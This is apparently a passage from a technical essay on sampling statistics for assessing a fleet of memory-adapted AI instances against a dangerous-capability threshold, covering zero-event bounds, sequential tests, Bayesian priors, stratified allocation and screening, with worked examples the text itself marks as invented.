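An instance may build up a large memory by doing the same thing many times. One of the busiest clients in the *ServeGen* data sent similarly structured requests with images of a single size throughout the 24 hours measured. An instance with memory and a workload like that would have little new to learn after the first few hundred requests. If memory helps mainly with repeated tasks, as in the banking experiment, the instance's score on a dangerous-capability test might hardly change, however long the heavy use continued.

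In OpenAI's data, heavy use often goes with varied use. Workers who reported saving more than ten hours a week used about eight times as many credits as those who reported saving none, and they used more tools across a wider range of tasks. This partly supports the proxy, but OpenAI measured benefit by workers' own estimates of time saved, which can rise without any change in what the model can do.

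A memory's content probably matters more than its size. Dash and colleagues found information about the user's mental states in 52% of entries, most often wishes, preferences or goals. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana became the entry "User likes Nirvana." A thousand such entries would make answers more personal but would not help anyone grow a pathogen. Neither memory study counted entries that hold procedural knowledge, such as why an experiment failed and how the user fixed it. Those entries would be more relevant to a capability threshold.

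Usage in the area being tested may be a better predictor than total usage. The 17-fold gap in coding messages could help an assessor testing for skill in computer intrusion, but it is of little use in testing for biology skills.

Usage can be a poor proxy for capability even when usage is a moderately good proxy for adaptation volume and adaptation volume is a moderately good proxy for capability. Suppose that, after suitable rescaling, the three jointly follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.6 between usage and adaptation volume and 0.5 between adaptation volume and capability. If usage affects capability only through adaptation volume, the correlation between usage and capability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

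These correlations are invented, but they show what an assessor could expect from testing only the busiest instances. If the example fleet has 1,000 exceeding personal memory states, a random sample of 10,000 states would include about 10 of them. The 10,000 states with the most adaptation volume would include about 230, and the 10,000 with the most usage about 84. Selecting by usage would therefore find about eight times as many as random sampling, which is enough to justify sampling busy instances as a separate stratum. However, more than 900 of the exceeding states would be outside that stratum, so the assessor would still have to sample the rest of the fleet to put an upper bound on *P*.

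## How many instances must be tested

Before testing begins, an assessor can calculate how large a random sample needs to be. The simplest calculation assumes that every instance has the same chance of selection, that the assessor draws instances one at a time rather than in groups that share an adapter, and that the test is always accurate. Dropping any of these assumptions changes the required sample size.

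### When no tested instance exceeds

Suppose a share *p* of a very large fleet exceeds the threshold. A randomly drawn instance falls below the threshold with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them all fall below it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor can rule out *p* at 95% confidence once this probability is no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence that the share of exceeding instances is below 1%, the assessor needs 299 tests with no exceeding instance. For 0.1% the number is 2,995, and for 0.01% it is 29,956. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* ≈ 3/*p* is a good approximation. Cutting the tolerated share to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level has a smaller effect. At a tolerated share of 0.1%, going from 95% to 99% increases the sample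 from 2,995 to 4,603.

The same formula gives the upper bound after *n* tests with no exceeding instance, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a complication can claim only that the risk is below about 3%. Similarly, if an assessor tests 100 personal memory states from the example fleet and finds none that exceed, up to about 30,000 of the million could still do so.

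### Large fleets and small ones

The size of the fleet does not appear in the formula, which treats each draw as if it left the fleet unchanged. In practice an assessor tests no instance twice, so every instance that turns out to be below the threshold slightly raises the exceeding share among those that remain. The hypergeometric distribution allows for this. If *K* of *N* instances exceed, the probability that a sample of *n* contains none of them is

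(*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

Inspectors who check plant shipments for pests face the same problem. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty against the spread of plant pests, publishes tables of sample sizes for them. These figures come from the IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), with AI instances in place of plants.

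| Fleet size | Tests for a share of 1% | Tests for a share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
| 2,000 | 277 | 1,553 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 2,950 |
| 200,000 | 298 | 2,972 |

For the example fleet's million personal memory states, the exact sample size at 0.1% prevalence is 2,990, only five fewer than for an infinite fleet. The IPPC accepts the simpler infinite-fleet formula whenever the sample is less than 5% of the total.

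Testing a fixed percentage of every fleet is therefore a poor rule. Suppose an assessor tested 2% of each fleet. If 1% of tenants exceeded the threshold, the sample of 40 tenants would reveal at least one of them only about a third of the time. The sample of 20,000 personal memory states would be nearly seven times as large as needed to bound the share exceeding the threshold at 0.1%.

The tenants are the harder population, although there are only 2,000 of them. A sample of 277 with no exceeding adapter bounds the share of exceeding tenants at 1%. Bounding it at 0.1% takes 1,553 tests, because 0.1% is just two tenants and the sample must have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This saves less than a quarter of the tests needed to cover every tenant. Excluding even a single exceeding tenant takes 1,900 tests.

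The figure of 1,553 is slightly strict because it rules out a share of exactly 0.1%, or two exceeding tenants, which the tolerance permits. An assessor who only has to rule out three or more can stop at 1,263 tests. In the large population, the same change reduces the number of tests by about three.

### When some tested instances exceed

One exceeding instance in the sample does not have to mean that the fleet fails, since the tolerated share is above zero. It does raise the upper bound. The standard exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the share *p* at which a sample with *x* or fewer exceeding instances would occur only 5% of the time:

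Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to *x*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* instances from *n*. With *x* = 0 this reduces to the earlier formula. For a tolerated share of 0.1%, the required sample grows as follows.

| Exceeding instances found | Tests needed to bound the share at 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
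| 3 | about 7,750 |

If the assessor planned 2,995 tests and found one exceeding instance, the bound would be about 0.16%, and the fleet would fail. Extending the sample to 4,740 and passing the fleet if no second exceeding instance is found would raise the error rate above 5%, because the fleet would have two chances to pass. A fleet with a true share of exactly 0.1% passes at the first attempt 5% of the time and at the second attempt another 2.6%, so the total error rate is 7.6%. An assessor who wants the option of a second attempt has to set stricter requirements in advance, for instance about 3,690 tests with no exceeding instance or 5,570 with at most one. Each of those has an error rate of 2.5%, so together they stay within 5%.

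Allowing for one exceeding instance from the start makes the test less likely to fail a fleet that is well within the tolerance. If the true share of exceeding instances is 0.02%, a fifth of what the assessor tolerates, a plan with 2,995 tests that allows none would fail the fleet 45% of the time. A plan with about 4,740 tests that allows one would fail it 25% of the time.

### Testing in sequence

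A sequential test lets the assessor look at the results after every instance and stop as soon as they are clear enough. Ordinary tests do not permit this, because anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

The classical solution is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The assessor chooses two shares, a bad one, *p*₁, and a good one, *p*₀. After *n* tests with *k* exceeding instances, the ratio

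*E* = (*p*₀/*p*₁)ᵏ × ((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

measures how much better the good share explains the results. If the assessor passes the fleet only when *E* reaches 20, the chance of passing a fleet with a share of *p*₁ or more is at most 1/20, however often the assessor looks. In the same way, failing the fleet when *E* drops to 1/20 limits the risk of failing a good one.

For the personal memory states, *p*₁ = 0.1% and *p*₀ = 0.01%. Each instance below the threshold multiplies *E* by about 1.0009, and each instance that exceeds it divides *E* by 10. With no exceeding instances, the fleet passes after 3,327 tests. One exceeding instance raises that to about 5,885. The fleet fails if two appear within the first 1,789 tests. If 1% of the fleet exceeded the threshold, ten times the tolerated share, the second exceeding instance would appear after about 200 tests on average.

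A fixed sample that limits both errors to 5% would need about 6,290 tests and would allow two exceeding instances. The sequential test takes about 4,200 on average if the true share is 0.01%, a third fewer, and 3,327 if the share is zero, 47% fewer. Even then, it takes 332 more tests than the simplest plan, which takes 2,995 and fails the fleet if a single exceeding instance is found. The IPPC likewise rules out sequential sampling when inspectors allow no infested unit in a sample of any size. The extra tests allow testing to continue when an exceeding instance turns up by chance.

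The sequential test is least useful when the true share lies between the two chosen values. When that share is about 0.04%, exceeding instances appear just often enough to cancel the evidence from the others, so testing can continue for a long time.

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's sequential test to check whether an update has lowered an AI agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. It reports that a fixed-sample test needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. The figure of 34 looks too low, since Wald's usual approximation gives about 54 in both cases, but even 54 is about half the fixed sample. The paper also cites the theorem that no other sequential test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average when either of the two hypotheses being tested is true.

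Newer tests let the assessor stop at any time, but this flexibility can reduce their power, meaning their ability to detect a real effect. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that such a test is equivalent to Wald's with one of the two stopping limits removed. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), which compares stopping rules for medical trials, these tests had only moderate power, and rules with a few looks at the data scheduled in advance did best. An assessor would probably test instances in batches anyway, so a schedule of looks seems the better choice.

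Sequential testing leaves the assessor free to decide when to stop, but the instances must still come from a random draw. If early results lead the assessor to pursue instances that look suspicious, the sample no longer bounds *P*. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about audits in general: a search that seeks out difficult cases cannot measure average performance. (An assessor can correct for unequal chances of selection, but only if those chances are known.)

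### From trials on one model to a sample of instances

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-event formula to AI safety tests, with *p* as the rate at which a model produces harmful output. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the test establishes only that this rate is below 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output in 59% of runs of the full set. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

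Kaur also links the sample size to the cost of a mistake. Let *L* be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let *O*₀ be the odds, before the test, that the model has the higher of two harm rates. A clean result, meaning no harmful output at all, multiplies those odds by some factor below 1. It justifies deployment if that factor is no larger than

τ = 1/(*L* × *O*₀)

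If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The evaluator needs 915 clean trials to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%, 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

Applied to the example fleet, the rule would require testing 9,204 personal memory states instead of 2,995, about three times as many. The stricter standard of evidence accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of two arises because Kaur compares the bad rate with half that rate, and a clean sample does less to separate 0.1% from 0.05% than from zero. The cost ratio has a limited effect because it enters through a logarithm. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds about 4,600 tests, an increase of half. The rule is therefore usable even when people disagree widely about how bad a missed failure would be.

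*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the absence of a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a limit on the model's success rate and tests whether the true rate is below it. The paper reports that a sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It also reports that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

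Corrections for testing several capabilities at once apply directly to a fleet. If the assessor gives separate verdicts on three capabilities and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is a false pass, the simplest correction divides the 5% by three. At a tolerated share of 0.1%, the sample grows from 2,995 to 4,093 instances, each tested for all three capabilities.

Both papers count trials on one model. Their formulas apply to a fleet only if *n* counts instances. Suppose an assessor gives 100 problems to each of 30 personal memory states, and no state reaches the threshold. The assessor has run 3,000 trials, about the number in the 0.1% calculation, but the sample contains only 30 instances, so the upper bound is 9.5%. More problems would show more precisely what those 30 can do, but nothing about the other 999,970. Giving 100 problems to each of 2,995 instances would take almost 300,000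 trials, so a fleet assessment is far more expensive than the figure of 2,995 suggests.

Kaur gives a similar warning about single models. An expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Kaur's example of this confusion is the Claude 2 model card, which reports a worrying response to 4 of 328 prompts. The developer sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were worrying. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to a worrying response, but not the share of responses that are worrying, which is what users would experience.

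The closest parallel to sampling instances is *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which has two steps. For each prompt, it explores the model's possible responses in order of probability and computes firm limits on the chance of an acceptable one. It then treats the prompts as a random sample and calculates a confidence interval for the share that are risky. In tests with adversarial contexts wrapped around a request, at least 42% of the contexts were risky for every model and task, at 95% confidence. An assessor of a fleet would need the second calculation, with memory states in place of contexts. The first step would be harder to transfer, because *BEAVER* evaluates single responses and a capability test may involve hours of work with tools.

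### How much the base model may count

All the calculations so far assume no prior knowledge of the fleet. But the developer has usually tested the base model at length, and it seems wasteful to ignore those results.

A Bayesian calculation can use such knowledge. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how probable each possible share seemed before sampling, and updates it with the results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the share lies in a given range, which an ordinary 95% bound does not provide.

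The usual prior for a share is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which act roughly as counts of exceeding and non-exceeding instances already seen. After *n* tests with *k* exceeding instances, they become *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. If *a* = 1 and the sample contains no exceeding instance, the upper bound is about 3/(*n* + *b*). A prior with *b* = 1,000 reduces the sample needed for an upper bound of 0.1% from 2,995 to 1,995, and a prior with *b* = 2,995 reduces it to zero.

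Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using prior knowledge. In their example, an established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be up to 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%, which lowers the upper bound to 0.11%.

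They also argue that a cautious estimate of one quantity can make the estimate of another less cautious. The newborn daughter of one of the three tested positive for a rare disorder, after the test had given correct negative results for about 13,000 other babies. Using the rule of three's cautious upper bound on the false positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. Using the prior they considered realistic, it was 5.3%. They therefore prefer an estimate that candidly reflects everything they know to one that uses a conservative value for a single input.

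Their analysis also shows that the required number of tests depends heavily on the choice of prior when the sample contains no events. For a 0.1% bound, a uniform prior requires 2,994 tests and the equally common Jeffreys prior (*a* = *b* = 0.5) about 1,920, although both are meant to express ignorance. Informative priors can differ far more. One with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000 and another with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 50 both imply an average exceeding share of about 0.1%. The first requires 1,995 tests and the second only about 215, because the second already gives an 88% probability that the share is below 0.1%, compared with 63% for the first. Few people could say which prior better describes their beliefs about a fleet of AI instances.

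The analogy with the contrast agent is also weaker than it looks. Results for the old agent are informative because doctors have reason to think the new one will behave similarly, but testing a fleet is meant to find out whether adapted instances behave like the base model. In the earlier calculation, the same base-model score was consistent with less than one exceeding state in the million or with about 106,000, depending on the spread between instances. Even thorough testing of the base model provides no information about that spread, so it gives little reason to reduce the sample.

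A uniform prior is absurd for a fleet whose base model scored far below *T*, since it gives a 50% probability that more than half the fleet exceeds *T*. But ruling out such extreme shares in advance saves almost no tests, because the first few dozen would rule them out anyway. A confident belief that the share is below about 0.3% (the 95% point of the prior with *b* = 1,000) would save thousands of tests, but a base-model score alone cannot support that belief. Kaur's rule raises the same issue through *O*₀. If the developer persuades the assessor that the odds of the bad rate are 1 to 10 instead of even, the required sample drops from 9,204 to 4,602.

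Testers who use a Bayesian analysis also need to plan when to stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, reports that Bayes factors, the Bayesian counterpart of *E*, are unaffected by the stopping rule only under particular conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

Earlier samples of adapted instances are a sounder basis for a prior than the base model, because they contain information about how much instances vary. There appears to be no published rule for how much weight to give them, but an assessor could discount them and state the discount. If last year's sample contained 2,000 instances from the same service and none exceeded the threshold, counting each as half an instance would reduce this year's sample at 0.1% from 2,995 to about 1,995. If the provider had since replaced the base model or the memory system, a weight close to zero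 would be easier to defend.

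## Stratified samples and two-phase screening

A simple random sample does not use what the provider knows about each instance. In the example fleet, a random sample of 3,000 personal memory states would include only about 30 heavy ones, although heavy states hold 40% of all adaptation volume. In stratified sampling, the assessor divides the fleet into groups called strata, draws a separate random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of each stratum.

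### Choosing the strata

Before drawing the sample, the assessor has to place every instance in exactly one stratum and count the instances in each. Usage intensity and adaptation volume are easy to stratify by because the provider already logs them. Stratification helps most when instances within a stratum resemble one another and the strata differ.

Domain may be a better basis for stratifying than volume. For a biology test, it would make sense to separate users and tenants who do laboratory work from everyone else. A provider usually knows a tenant's industry from the contract, but it would have to analyse a user's personal memory to identify the domain.

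Stratifying by tenant size is useful for estimating *Q*, the usage share, because an exceeding adapter at a company with 50,000 seats reaches more people than one at a company with 50. Auditors often go further and draw items in proportion to their size. In the example fleet, all tenants have 200 seats, so they could be stratified only by domain.

If a few units matter far more than the rest, the assessor can test every one of those few. *Design of a Replicated Sample to Measure the Change in Value* (1961) describes a manufacturer's inventory of about 20,000 parts. The design put the most valuable parts in one stratum to be inspected completely and divided the others into three strata sampled at different rates.

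Suppose that 100 of the example fleet's 2,000 tenants work in the life sciences. The assessor could test all 100 of their adapters and 1,200 of the other 1,900. If none exceeds, the assessor can rule out three or more exceeding tenants at 95% confidence. A simple random sample would need 1,263 tests to do the same, so checking all of the most worrying tenants takes only 37 more.

### Dividing the tests among the strata

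Let *W*ₕ = *N*ₕ/*N* be the share of the fleet in stratum *h*, *n*ₕ the number of tests there, and *p*ₕ its exceeding share. The estimate of *P* is the weighted sum of the shares found in the samples. If each sample is small compared with its stratum, the variance of this estimate is

*V* = Σ *W*ₕ² *S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ, where *S*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ))

*S*ₕ is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no result within the stratum. It is largest when half the instances exceed the threshold and close to zero when hardly any do.

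One more test in stratum *h* lowers *V* by about *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ² and costs *c*ₕ. If a unit of money reduced the variance more in one stratum than in another, the assessor could improve the estimate by moving money to the first. At the best division, *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/(*c*ₕ*n*ₕ²) is therefore the same everywhere, which gives

*n*ₕ ∝ *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / √*c*ₕ

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman (1934), who derived it for equal costs. According to *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, Gram had anticipated the result in 1883, and Tschuprow and Kowalsky in the 1920s.

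The formula uses the share of states in each stratum that exceed the threshold, which is unknown before testing. For the example fleet, we assume that 0.01% of light states, 0.1% of medium states and 3% of heavy states exceed it. The total is then 480 states, or 0.048% of the fleet, which is within the tolerance. If all tests cost the same, the formula divides 3,000 tests as follows.

| Group | Assumed exceeding share | Exceeding states | Tests, proportional to size | Tests, Neyman |
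|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.01% | 90 | 2,700 | 1,992 |
| Medium | 0.1% | 90 | 270 | 630 |
| Heavy | 3% | 300 | 30 | 378 |

The Neyman split gives about 66% of the tests to light states, 21% to medium and 13% to heavy. The proportional split has about 2.6 times the variance and would need 7,700 tests to match the Neyman split. It has only 2% less variance than a simple random sample. If a heavy state cost four times as much to test as the others, for instance because its long memory made every request more expensive, the heavy group's share would fall from 13% to about 7%.

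The allocation usually gives sample sizes that aren't whole numbers. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, avoids rounding by adding tests one at a time. Raising a stratum's sample from *m* − 1 to *m* lowers the variance of the estimated total by *N*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/((*m* − 1)*m*), so each new test goes to the stratum with the largest reduction. Rounding hardly matters with thousands of tests, but it can matter when a stratum has a few dozen tenants.

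Experiments with language models have found smaller gains from Neyman allocation. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark by checking a sample of its answers, stratified by the model's reported confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points with an equal split across strata, 2.46 with a proportional split, and 2.41 with a Neyman split based on the true variances. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model to form strata and estimate the variances for a larger one. The squared error was 84% of that from simple random sampling with its Neyman split, and 91% with a proportional split.

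Those gains are small because accuracy is rarely close to 0% or 100% in every stratum. *S*ₕ falls only from 0.5 to 0.3 as accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. In the example fleet, *S*ₕ is 17 times as large for heavy states as for light ones, so Neyman allocation could help far more with a rare capability if the assumed shares are roughly right.

### When the assumed shares are wrong

Neyman warned that a mistaken adjustment can be worse than none, and recommended a proportional sample when the assessor has no sound basis for another split. If all three groups in the example fleet had the same exceeding share, the split above would give a variance 26% higher than a proportional split.

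Neyman also warned against neglecting an unpromising stratum. In a study of the Polish working class, he generally advised against leaving out districts where workers were only 5% of the population, because such districts can contain as many workers in total as those where workers are more common, and their families may live quite differently. The same concern applies to the light states. At an exceeding share of 0.01%, they contain as many exceeding instances as the medium group, and at 0.1% they would contain three times as many as the heavy group.

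Assessors usually estimate *S*ₕ from a small pilot, but this fails for rare events. A pilot of 30 light states would contain no exceeding instance 99.7% of the time. The estimated *S*ₕ would then be zero, and the formula would assign the largest group no tests. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead treats allocation as a sequence of decisions in which the assessor learns the variances from the same tests that produce the estimate. This avoids a separate pilot, but the assessor still needs a minimum sample in every stratum, because a run of clean results is weak evidence that a stratum has no exceeding instances.

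### The cost of oversampling heavy users

Neyman allocation minimises the variance of an estimate, but an assessor who hopes to pass a fleet needs a low upper bound when testing finds nothing, which calls for a different sample.

If stratum *h* has exceeding share *p*ₕ, the probability that no tested instance exceeds in any stratum is about e^(−Σ*n*ₕ*p*ₕ). This is at least 5% as long as Σ*n*ₕ*p*ₕ is no more than about 3. Without any assumption about where the exceeding instances are, the upper bound is the largest Σ*W*ₕ*p*ₕ that satisfies this condition. Raising *p*ₕ by a small amount adds to the fleet's exceeding share in proportion to *W*ₕ and uses up the allowance of 3 in proportion to *n*ₕ. In the worst case, all exceeding instances are therefore in the stratum with the most instances per test:

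upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest *W*ₕ/*n*ₕ

The Neyman split oversamples heavy users, which improves the estimate but loosens the upper bound when every test is clean. The light group has the largest *W*ₕ/*n*ₕ, with 90% of the fleet but only 1,992 of the 3,000 tests. If all 3,000 are clean, the bound is about 0.135%, or 1,350 exceeding states, and the fleet fails. With a proportional split, *W*ₕ/*n*ₕ is the same in every stratum, so the bound is 0.1% and the fleet passes. The Neyman split would need about 4,060 clean tests to reach the same bound.

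Choi and colleagues come closest to describing this conflict. They show that a proportional split gives the tightest guarantee under Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the accuracy in each stratum, while a Neyman split gives the lowest variance. But Hoeffding's inequality is much too loose for rare events. With 3,000 tests split proportionally, its margin is about 2.2 percentage points, about 22 times the bound for a clean sample.

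Searching for the worst case is a standard method for stratified yes-or-no data. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a textbook chapter, describes a version by Wendell and Schmee that checks every way of distributing a given number of cases across the strata. This becomes impractical beyond about three strata, because even 300 cases in ten strata of 400 items allow some 6 × 10¹⁶ arrangements. For a clean sample, the formula above avoids the search. The chapter also covers a simpler method that adds up separate bounds for each stratum. For the example fleet, it gives about 0.25% for the Neyman split and 0.40% for the proportional one. These bounds are much looser because the method assumes the worst in all strata at once.

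If the assumed shares were right, the Neyman sample would contain about 12 exceeding instances, 11 of them heavy, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in a million. A clean sample therefore refutes the assumptions behind the allocation, so the assessor can't keep using them to argue that light states are safe.

The penalty would disappear under the much weaker assumption that light states exceed no more often than medium ones, and medium ones no more often than heavy ones. The worst case is then an equal share of exceeding states in all three groups, and the bound for the Neyman split returns to 0.1%. The assumption is plausible, but no experiment has tested it, and a memory's content may matter more than its size.

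A sample that contains some exceeding instances can also miss those in the light group. Suppose the Neyman sample contains 11 exceeding heavy states, one exceeding medium state and no exceeding light states. The estimate is 0.043%, and the normal approximation puts the upper bound at 0.071%, so the fleet appears to pass. But the approximation treats the light group's variance as zero because the sample contains no exceeding light states. If 0.1% of all light states were exceeding, the share for the whole fleet would be 0.129%, above the tolerance, and the light sample would still contain no exceeding states 14% of the time.

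Auditors of insurance claims face a similar problem when they use a stratified sample to bound a small share of underpaid claims. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* compares intervals for this purpose, including some that correct for the skewed distribution of such estimates. For small populations such as the tenants, *On uncertainty of a proportion from a stratified random sample* (Hamada, Mitchell and Necker, 2015) presents an exact type of upper bound that accounts for sampling without replacement.

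The assessor can meet both aims by running more tests. Another of Wright's algorithms finds the best allocation when each stratum has a minimum sample size. The assessor can set a minimum of 2,695 light states, which keeps the assumption-free bound at 0.1%, and still test 630 medium and 378 heavy states. The total is 3,703, about a quarter more than the simplest plan. If the assumed shares are right, the estimate is also slightly more precise than with the original Neyman split, because the light group gets more tests.

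A design that finds many failures can still estimate their frequency badly. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared seven sampling designs on DistilBERT, a small language model, which classified texts as positive or negative. With 200 tests, a stratified design based on the model's confidence found 70 to 79 errors on average, depending on the data set, while simple random sampling found 17 to 22. Yet the stratified design gave the least accurate estimates of the error rate. DeepEST, an adaptive design that oversamples likely errors and corrects its estimates accordingly, found many errors and estimated their rate fairly accurately. The study covers only one small model and one task, and the model misclassified 8% to 11% of texts, so the results may not carry over to populations where fewer than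 0.1% of instances exceed a capability threshold.

### Separate verdicts for each stratum

A fleet can pass at 0.1% even if a much higher share of a small group within it exceeds. If none of the 30 heavy states in the proportional sample exceeds, up to 9.5% of all heavy states could still exceed. Bounding the share at 0.1% in each of the three groups takes about 8,500 tests, nearly three times as many as for the whole fleet. Doing the same for 20 large domains would take almost 60,000 tests.

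*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies when an evaluator can avoid this multiplication. The paper considers one fixed model that has to work in *m* environments, each with its own distribution of problems. The evaluator wants to know the model's average loss in every environment to within ε. In the worst case, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to *m*/ε², so the evaluator gains almost nothing over testing each environment separately. This is true even if the evaluator only wants to know the loss in the worst environment.

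The evaluator can do better if the environments overlap. The method draws problems from one shared pool and, for each environment, gives more weight to the problems that are common there. The required number of tests then grows in proportion to

(1 + *V*_χ) × log(*m*/δ) / ε²

Here δ is the permitted chance of error, and *V*_χ, the χ²-radius, measures how far the environments lie from the best shared pool. If the environments are similar, *V*_χ is small and their number has only a logarithmic effect. If they have no problems in common, *V*_χ is *m* − 1 and the advantage disappears.

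The result does not reduce the testing needed to judge every instance. One could treat each personal memory as an environment, since it is text that the same base model reads, but a test with one user's memory attached is not a test with another's, so a million different memories would have no overlap. The result could help when one instance faces several related tests, such as microbiology and biochemistry problems that draw on the same laboratory skills.

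Wu and colleagues also prove that finite testing cannot generally establish that a system never fails, even for simple programs. If 201 failing inputs form one block among 2⁴⁰ possible inputs (about a trillion), a billion queries would miss the block at least 80% of the time. The evaluator needs a known structure connecting the tested inputs with the untested ones. Instances that exceed the capability threshold might similarly cluster in an untested part of a fleet. A quick screen can connect the tested instances with the untested ones if the assessor knows how well the screen works.

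### Screening before testing

When the provider lacks the information needed to form strata, the assessor can use two-phase sampling, also called double sampling. The assessor takes a cheap measurement on many instances, uses it to sort them into strata, and then gives the full test to a few instances from each stratum. Neyman published the theory in 1938. *Note on the double sampling method* (Kono, 1950) restates his results and works out when the method beats a simple random sample at the same total cost.

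If the assessor takes *M* cheap measurements and runs *m* full tests, and the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

(σ²/*m*) × [1 − (1 − *m*/*M*) × ρ²*D*]

Here σ² is the variance of the full test's scores, ρ is the correlation between the two measures, and *D* is the share of the cheap measure's variance that lies between strata (0.92 with eight suitably chosen strata). If the correlation is 0.3, as in the earlier invented example of usage and capability, screening lowers the variance by at most 9%, and the cost of the cheap measurements may cancel the gain. If the correlation is 0.9, the limit is 81%. The formula applies to average scores, not to the share of instances above a threshold.

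Other fields also use two-phase designs. *Optimal sampling strategies* (Reilly, 1996) discusses epidemiological studies that collect cheap data on everyone and expensive data on a subsample. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), a machine scores every item, and people score a stratified subsample chosen by Neyman allocation. *On Variances of Estimators of a Total Population Under Several Procedures* (1976) recommends carefully calculating the expected variances and costs before deciding whether to screen out irrelevant units in advance.

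If the assessor can screen every instance in the fleet, the flagged and unflagged instances become two strata of known size. Suppose a screen flags 1% of the personal memory states, or 10,000, and the assessor tests 1,500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged states. If none exceeds, the assumption-free bound is 3 × 0.99/1,500, or about 0.2%. That is twice the bound from 3,000 tests without a screen, because half the tests went to 1% of the fleet.

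The bound on the whole fleet changes if the assessor knows the screen's catch rate, the share of all exceeding instances that it flags. The clean sample of flagged states limits the exceeding ones to 0.2% of the 10,000, or 20. If the catch rate is at least 90%, those 20 are at least 90% of all exceeding states, so the whole fleet has at most about 22, or 0.002%. The next table gives the bound for other catch rates, with the same 3,000 clean tests.

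| Catch rate the assessor can rely on | Upper bound on the exceeding share | Exceeding states |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0022% | 22 |
| 50% | 0.0040% | 40 |
| 10% | 0.018% | 183 |
| 1% (no better than chance) | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| None | 0.20% | 1,980 |

The tests are identical in every row, so the ninetyfold difference between the top and bottom rows comes entirely from what the assessor knows about the screen. Even a screen with a catch rate of only 10% would lower the bound to less than a fifth of what a simple random sample achieves, if the assessor could be sure of that rate.

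### What could serve as a screen

Memory size is the easiest candidate to measure, but its catch rate is very uncertain. If the exceeding shares assumed for the Neyman split hold, the largest 1% of memories include 300 of the 480 exceeding states, a catch rate of 63%. If adaptation volume and capability instead have a correlation of 0.5, as assumed earlier, the catch rate is only about 23%. Both assumptions are invented. A cap on memory size would also make the screen nearly useless.

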